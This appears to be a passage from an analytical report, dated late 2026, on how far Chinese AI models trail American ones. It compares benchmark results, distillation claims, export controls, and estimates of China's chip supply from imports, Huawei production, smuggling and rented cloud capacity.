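Chinese companies' own results usually imply a much shorter lag than outside tests do. In DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI got similar results on some well-known public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

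Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Epoch AI likewise finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for public tests.

CAISI is not neutral between the United States and China, and outsiders cannot check a private test. But it took some precautions by choosing its benchmarks before seeing the results, running the Chinese models on its own servers, and reproducing the developers' published GPQA scores to rule out a faulty setup.

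Tuning for benchmarks is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored nearly the same as V4 Pro, with 87 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 41 percent on PortBench. Easy tests hide differences that harder ones reveal, whichever country the models come from. Chinese models have also done badly on difficult public tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none.

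The evaluators also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models succeeded in six and seven. GLM-5.2, released only a month before Kimi K3, had reached step 11.

Chinese models do worse in some kinds of use, but not all. They do better in user votes, which reflect one kind of use, than on the ECI, and fall behind mainly on long or unusually hard tasks. American models can also do well in user votes but fall behind on hard tasks. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall list but scored little more than half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of difficult professional work.

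### Where the newest models stood in November 2026

The standing of Chinese models changed quickly during 2026. When Kimi K3 came out, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States to weeks (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

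Arena's ratings followed a similar course. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) put Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max only 13 points below the leader of the overall list at the beginning of August. In the week to November 22, the highest-rated Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 39 points below the leader. The November ratings below come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). A dash means that it gives no rating. DeepSeek's price is the off-peak rate.

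| Model | Developer | Overall rating | Web-development rating | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 | 1824 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | – | 1766 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 | 1769 | $10 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | – | 1751 | $4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1482 | 1683 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | – | 1658 | $0.60 |
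| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 1482 | – | $4.40 |

Qwen4-Max was the best Chinese model at building web pages. It scored 15 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, which is within the margin of error. It scored 73 points below Fable 5.2, which means users would prefer Fable's page about 60 percent of the time. Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were further behind.

The American lead was larger on harder work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 percent. American models took the first six places, and the sixth scored 10.1 percent, so no Chinese model scored higher than about half of Astra's score. The true difference may be greater, because safety filters blocked Astra and Fable 5.2 from some tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

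A Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE, also put American models ahead. In its November results, reported in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 71.8. Among Chinese models, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 59.0 and GLM-5.3 50.7. These tests predate Fable 5.2.

Price is the clearest Chinese advantage. V4.1 Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, but early outside tests suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Cheap tokens don't always make a task cheap, since a weaker model may need more of them or fail. Kan and colleagues compared scores with the cost of their tasks and found that OpenAI's models gave the best results at almost every budget, while V4.1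 Flash did so only at very low budgets.

The lag in months for late November can only be estimated roughly, by projecting earlier trends. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and would reach 161 in late December, which would put its best model just under 160 in November. American models reached that level in April, about seven months earlier. This lag is within the range of the earlier measurements, but one strong release from Alibaba or DeepSeek could make the estimate wrong.

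### Models that American companies have not released

Comparing public release dates can understate how far Chinese models trail American ones, because companies finish models before they release them. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. It announced the model on April 7, for selected organizations only, and released the comparable Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. If Moonshot matches that level on December 23, as scaling01 projected, it will be six and a half months behind the public release, eight and a half behind the announcement and ten behind Anthropic's internal use.

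Chinese companies also test models before releasing them, so estimates of the gap should be adjusted only for the difference between American and Chinese delays. American companies probably wait longer. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing could add about a month to American delays, and Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Adding the full three and a half months to every estimate would overstate the gap, though, because Mythos was an unusually cautious release.

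### How followers keep up with less compute

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11 times as much. GPT-5 scored less than two points higher on the ECI. Scher's central estimate is that the compute needed to catch up falls 20-fold a year, which would have produced only about a fourfold saving over that time. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but Chinese developers clearly reach a given level with much less training compute than the first company to get there.

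One reason is that followers can skip experiments that failed for the leader. A leader might have to fund ten large-scale experiments to find one idea that works, while a follower that learns which one worked can fund just that one. Sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough. OpenAI kept most of the method behind o1-preview secret, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

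Developers also save effort by building on published methods. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, and Chinese developers release the weights of most of their leading models, so competitors can study and build on them. American companies publish less about their best models than they once did, but ideas still move between the two countries through papers and people. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, returned to China from the United States.

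Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer that is behind skip some of the work of producing good training examples. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such activity to Chinese companies.

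This is reasonable evidence that distillation took place, but it does not show how much the Chinese models gained. A company can see which accounts collected its model's answers, but not what a competitor's training data contained or how the competitor's model would have performed without those answers. The term "distillation" also covers different practices, and scaling01 applies it even to using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's work.

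To estimate when large-scale distillation began, scaling01 looked for an unnatural acceleration in benchmark scores. Starting between August and October 2025, Chinese models improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite their developers' smaller resources. But scaling01 does not consider this a good estimate, because catching up is easier than leading, the index rewards skills that developers can train directly with reinforcement learning, and the comparison selected the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest.

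The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks may be another clue. Safeguards on American companies' public models block help with attacks, so a competitor would find it hard to copy that skill from the models' answers. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because CAISI found its cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a shorter lag than its overall six months.

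Distillation also cannot easily explain why some Chinese models match or beat the models they supposedly learned from. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing low-level GPU code, and for a time it led Arena's web-development list. A model trained only to imitate another rarely surpasses it. To surpass it, a developer needs its own training tasks and graders, and enough chips to run many attempts. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers make their models good enough for reinforcement learning to work, and their own engineering then improved the models further.

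### The constraints on Chinese developers

Following takes fewer resources than leading, but it still requires people, data and chips. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that observers overrate China's advantages in several of these. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies pay researchers roughly an eighth of what American companies do. The shortage of compute also makes recruiting harder, because researchers have less freedom to test new ideas. Of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

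Chinese and American developers pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet data. China's large population of internet users has not given its developers better training data, because only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat keep their data closed to outsiders, including other Chinese companies. The specialized examples and tasks used in post-training are becoming more important, and China's industry for producing them is young. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026.

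Chinese companies buy tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, often from American suppliers. But they still have to run the model's attempts at those tasks on their own chips, so the shift towards this kind of training makes a shortage of compute harder to avoid. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but the extra electricity does not make up for the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers cannot get.

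## How much computing power does China have?

Chinese developers import chips legally, buy Chinese-made ones, obtain smuggled ones and rent chips in foreign data centers. Nobody has a complete count of any of these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates each source separately, mostly for chips sold by the end of 2025:

| Source of computing power | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
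|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Sales data and company reports support the first two figures. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips, which make up just over half of the total, come from simulations based on press reports, court cases and a lot of guesswork.

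### Legal imports

Nvidia and AMD are public companies, so outsiders can estimate their sales to China fairly well. Nearly half of the legal total comes from the H20, a weak chip that exists because of American export rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processors as the A100 and H100. A year later the United States restricted those too, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic performance of an H200.

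Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States began requiring a license for them in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. The 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That unit ignores memory, where the H20 is strong, and ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. The H100e total therefore understates how useful China's legal imports are for inference and overstates how useful they are for training.

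### Export rules and Chinese import policy in December 2026

Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell the much stronger H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and chips that pass through the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent tariff.

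The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. President Trump suggested in a November interview that this could change in two or three years, once Blackwell is no longer the most advanced generation (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

In practice, China has limited H200 imports more than the United States has. The Commerce Department approved more than 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Reuters, cited in Cybernews, *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*). But in July a senior American official told Congress that very few had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

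The first sizable deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips came in August, when Beijing began granting import licenses case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong, where those chips had to stay, lacks the electricity to run them.

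By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17 Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. In the quarter that ended on October 25, it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200.

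That revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 stored chips. In known bulk sales, the similar H100 sold for about $25,000 per chip, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the reported number is too high. An H200 counts as one H100e, so 600,000 of them would increase the stock that Chinese companies had legally bought or made by the end of 2025 by about half.

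At the beginning of December, American law allowed H200 sales under license, but Beijing was letting in few of the chips and Nvidia was shipping none. This could change quickly. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the announcement and returned within about two weeks, according to the Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

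### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power in Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip division comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are so much weaker that together they match only 70,500 Nvidia H100s. Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and several smaller companies supply the rest.

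These figures use manufacturers' stated performance, and real performance is probably lower. On paper, a 910C delivers about 77 percent of an H100's performance, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only 60 percent, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025).

Many of these chips were also designed in China but made elsewhere. Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of export controls. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The existing stock is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce by themselves.

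Epoch AI's study *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. Huawei's chips would be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Using the ends of the study's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei raises that share to only 6 percent.

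### Older production processes

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Export controls keep these machines out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

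A designer can make up for lower density with a larger piece of silicon (a die), but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, then

share of good dies = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters to show how the share of working dies falls as dies get larger. If 70 percent of the phone processor dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work at the same defect density.

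This probably explains why Huawei's Ascend 950 has smaller dies than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C combines two dies of about 665 square millimeters, many of them made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400 square millimeters and relies much more on SMIC. With the defect density in the example, the smaller size would raise the share of good dies from about 18 to 35 percent. It also makes the chip weaker, with about half the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. McGuire, writing before the 950 came out, saw the planned drop in performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

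Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. McGuire compared the companies' published roadmaps and got a ratio of 17.

### High-bandwidth memory

In 2026, memory limits Huawei's output even more than processors do. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had by then stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its share this year. The study matches each type of chip to the memory that Huawei can get for it:

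| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a kind used in phones and laptops, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage, but it moves data slowly, so it is better at processing prompts than at generating answers. The exact mix is uncertain, and the estimate of the smuggled portion is close to a guess, but the total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

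CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast. It assigned 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Yet if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Multiplying two ratios shows why:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte. Together these give a gap of almost 200-fold.
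- In 2028, the ratios are 11 and 9, which give a gap of about 100-fold.

More memory would help Huawei less each year because its processors are falling further behind. But the 1 percent figure is a pessimistic baseline, because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Together with the stockpile, these account for five sixths of Huawei's production in 2026. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for agents, Huawei would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

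### Could domestic supply grow faster?

Analysts have underestimated Huawei's chip production before. McGuire used two scenarios for 2025, a median one with 400,000 chips and a deliberately aggressive one with 800,000, which was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips that year. Its estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two scenarios for that year. Stockpiled foreign parts, which Huawei can't use again, explain part of the unexpected output. Even in the aggressive scenario, where Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, they would provide only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster.

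In the most optimistic projection, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. This assumes that by the end of that year China processes 2 million memory wafers a month, rather than the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei's output would then be roughly 14 to 20 times its 2026 level, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

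Others argue for comparing whole systems instead of single chips. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, says that China can link weaker chips into large systems with fast optical networks, shared memory and well-adapted software. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and plans one of 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Better systems can bring each chip closer to its theoretical performance, but the number of chips still limits total computing power. McGuire calculates that even in the aggressive scenario, Huawei would have enough chips for only about 600 of the largest systems by 2027.

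Huawei could also gain by improving its software. Its programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and DeepSeek gave up trying to train a model on Ascend chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to find and fix such problems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, at least skilled teams can now do large training runs on Chinese hardware.

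For the years after 2030, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, and Chinese packaging companies have long experience with related work. But the first AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser layers. China may also develop its own EUV machines. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume production in 2027, and noted that SMIC's 7-nanometer chips had surprised experts in 2022. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will arrive before 2030. China's domestic supply will probably grow quickly but remain a small fraction of Nvidia's for the rest of the decade.

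### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number diverted and the number sold separately and combined the results.

The supply-side estimate of about 282,000 H100e is the sum of allegations from indictments and investigative journalism. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of it. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported some 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in the company's data centers. Neither case is proven, and some of the chips may never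 have reached China. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to the country.

The researchers discounted the allegations for such doubts, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends largely on this scaling. Their median assumption is that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, so they count each known chip as four. At a detection rate of 10 percent, each would count as ten, and at 80 percent, as 1.25. The assumption is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

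The demand-side estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, with sales ranging from a few dozen chips to thousands. The median is 530,000 H100e for the supply-side estimate and 700,000 for the demand-side estimate. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that a large disagreement would have been surprising, and both estimates rely partly on the same cases.

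Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100e for both years combined, which is below Epoch AI's median mainly because ChinaTalk assumes fewer of the powerful Blackwell chips in 2025. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another large indictment could change the estimates again.

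Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the largest known cases, but customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much firmer evidence of purchases on a far smaller scale. Chinese procurement records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

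### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that Commerce Department guidance treated computing capacity as a service, and that a provider was not exporting if it shipped nothing to the customer. Cloud companies don't publish how much computing capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

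King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e of US compute. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracts chips that belong to Chinese companies or to firms without a cloud business, and chips that American AI developers use. That leaves about 9 million for rent, and Chinese customers would have to rent all of them to reach the upper bound. The lower bound is the sum of deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true amount is probably close to the lower bound.

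ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million comes from a simulation of known projects plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is unconvincing, since the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the data center. A reader of the article mentioned a more plausible obstacle, China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad.

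The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls said that a new rule would stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around US limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the rule covers anything near the size of a serious AI cluster. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

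Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a license, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. It is uncertain whether they will get one, and the rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed the bill.

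China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but a week later Beijing extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other critical minerals, which analysts read as a decision to wait. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that smuggled chips would supply another 7 percent. Strict enforcement could therefore hurt Chinese developers more than any change in the rules for the H200.

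### Comparing the totals

| Estimate | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world stock, or about 1.1 million H100e |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Smuggled chips only, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) |
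| ChinaTalk, demand side | Chips that China's AI use implies | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) |
| A forecast from early 2026 | Chips acquired during 2026, without rentals | 320,000 B300s' worth, or about 800,000 H100e |
| CSIS | Number of accelerators at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | 4.6 million chips |

Most of these estimates are consistent after accounting for which chips each one counts. The 5 percent estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese manufacturers. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips total 1.16 million H100e, nearly the same amount as Epoch AI's estimate. The smaller manufacturers add about 200,000 H100e and smuggling adds between 450,000 and 660,000, so roughly 1.8 million to 2 million H100e were physically in China at the end of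 2025, or 9 to 10 percent of the world stock. Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs records estimates that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China.

Rented chips bring China's total close to 3 million, but foreign companies own them, and they are also counted in those companies' totals. ChinaTalk's statement that China has access to more than an eighth of the world's computing power is correct only if rented chips are included.

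CSIS's total is the largest because it counts an H20 the same as an H100. Weighted by the average performance of each type, its 4.6 million accelerators equal roughly 1.9 million H100e. That is probably still too high, because CSIS assumed sales of 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times the number in Epoch AI's data, and wrote before it was clear how many H20s China would receive.

ChinaTalk's demand-side article looks like independent confirmation, because its author did not know the supply-side result. (It quotes that result as 2.7 million, although the published parts add up to slightly more than 2.8 million.) The article estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses require the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly. Deployed chips are busy about 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 H100 equivalents. Training adds 128,000,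 for a total of 558,000. The article assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, which implies that China has bought the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (558,000 / 0.2).

The last step corrects for idle chips a second time, because the 558,000 already include chips that are waiting for requests or for the next training run. The chips at work at a given moment are the 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 in training, and dividing their sum by 20 percent gives 1.4 million. The 20 percent is a rough judgment based on conversations, and the article allows for anything from 10 to 30 percent. The match with the supply-side total is therefore mostly a coincidence.

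The forecast for 2026 was close on the total but wrong about the sources. In it, imported H200s made up about 60 percent of the new computing power and Huawei chips about 25 percent, or some 200,000 H100e. Few H200s have entered the mainland, and Epoch AI now expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei, more than four times the forecast. Added to the 1.8 million to 2 million already in China, that would give the country nearly 3 million by the end of 2026, not counting any new smuggling. China's share of the world's computing power will still have fallen, because Nvidia alone will have added 23 million H100e.

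### What official exaflop totals count

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in exaflops, or quintillions of operations per second. These are hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the operations, because a chip can do many more simple calculations than exact ones. According to a government speech, China had 1,590 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That equals 800,000 H100s if these are 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if they are 16-bit, which is close to estimates of the computing power physically in China.

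An older and better-known target, 300 exaflops by 2025, refers to 32-bit operations and covers all national capacity, including supercomputers and ordinary data centers, according to Hanso (2025) in *More than Meets the AI*. CSIS compared this target with 8,840 exaflops for the leading American AI developers and concluded that the developers had 30 times as much. But the American figure uses low-precision operations, at 4 petaflops per H100. In standard 32-bit arithmetic an H100 reaches about 0.067 petaflops, so the same American chips would total only about 150 exaflops, half the Chinese target, though neither ratio is a useful measure of AI computing power.

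### Horinger and other large sites

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI followed the construction on satellite images, judged from the cooling towers when each building began operating, and used company statements about the chips. The first building opened in June 2025 with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s, and two more opened by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 in late December and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

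On Epoch AI's figures, the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 14 to 19 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts Horinger at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. With Horinger's present 81,000 H100e, that implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the largest site as 1.5 million, which would make Horinger's share 5.4 percent. The two figures may be from different dates, since Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site doubles every seven months, and at that pace it takes less than three months to go from 1.2 million to 1.5 million. Alternatively, the 7 percent may include Horinger's next building, which would bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e, or 7 percent of 1.5 million.

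Z.ai's reported gigawatt site would provide about 480,000 H100e if it used Huawei chips and matched Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity. That is around a third of the computing power of the largest American site. Filling the site would take more than half of Huawei's expected chip output for 2026, and Z.ai would have to compete for those chips with every other Chinese developer. Power is fairly easy to obtain in China, so a site's planned wattage is weak evidence of how much computing it will do.

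## Why is the US–China race hard to forecast from compute figures?

Forecasts of the race often begin with the number of chips in each country, but chips improve a country's best models only if they work well together, one developer gets enough of them, and that developer uses them for training and experiments. A competitor may also match those models with less computing power by copying them. Each of these factors changes how the two countries compare, mostly by amounts that outsiders can only estimate.

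### What an uncertain count is worth in months

As an illustration, suppose that China has 1 million H100e on one count and 2.7 million on another, and that a larger stock means proportionally larger training runs. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so the difference between the counts is worth

ln 2.7 / ln 5 ≈ 0.62 years

or about seven months of growth. That is as long as the average lag that Epoch AI measured, so choosing the wrong count could produce an error as large as the American lead.

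These figures are close to the estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, which differ mainly because only ChinaTalk's includes smuggled and rented chips. Neither estimate measures training compute, because a country's chips also run chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance.

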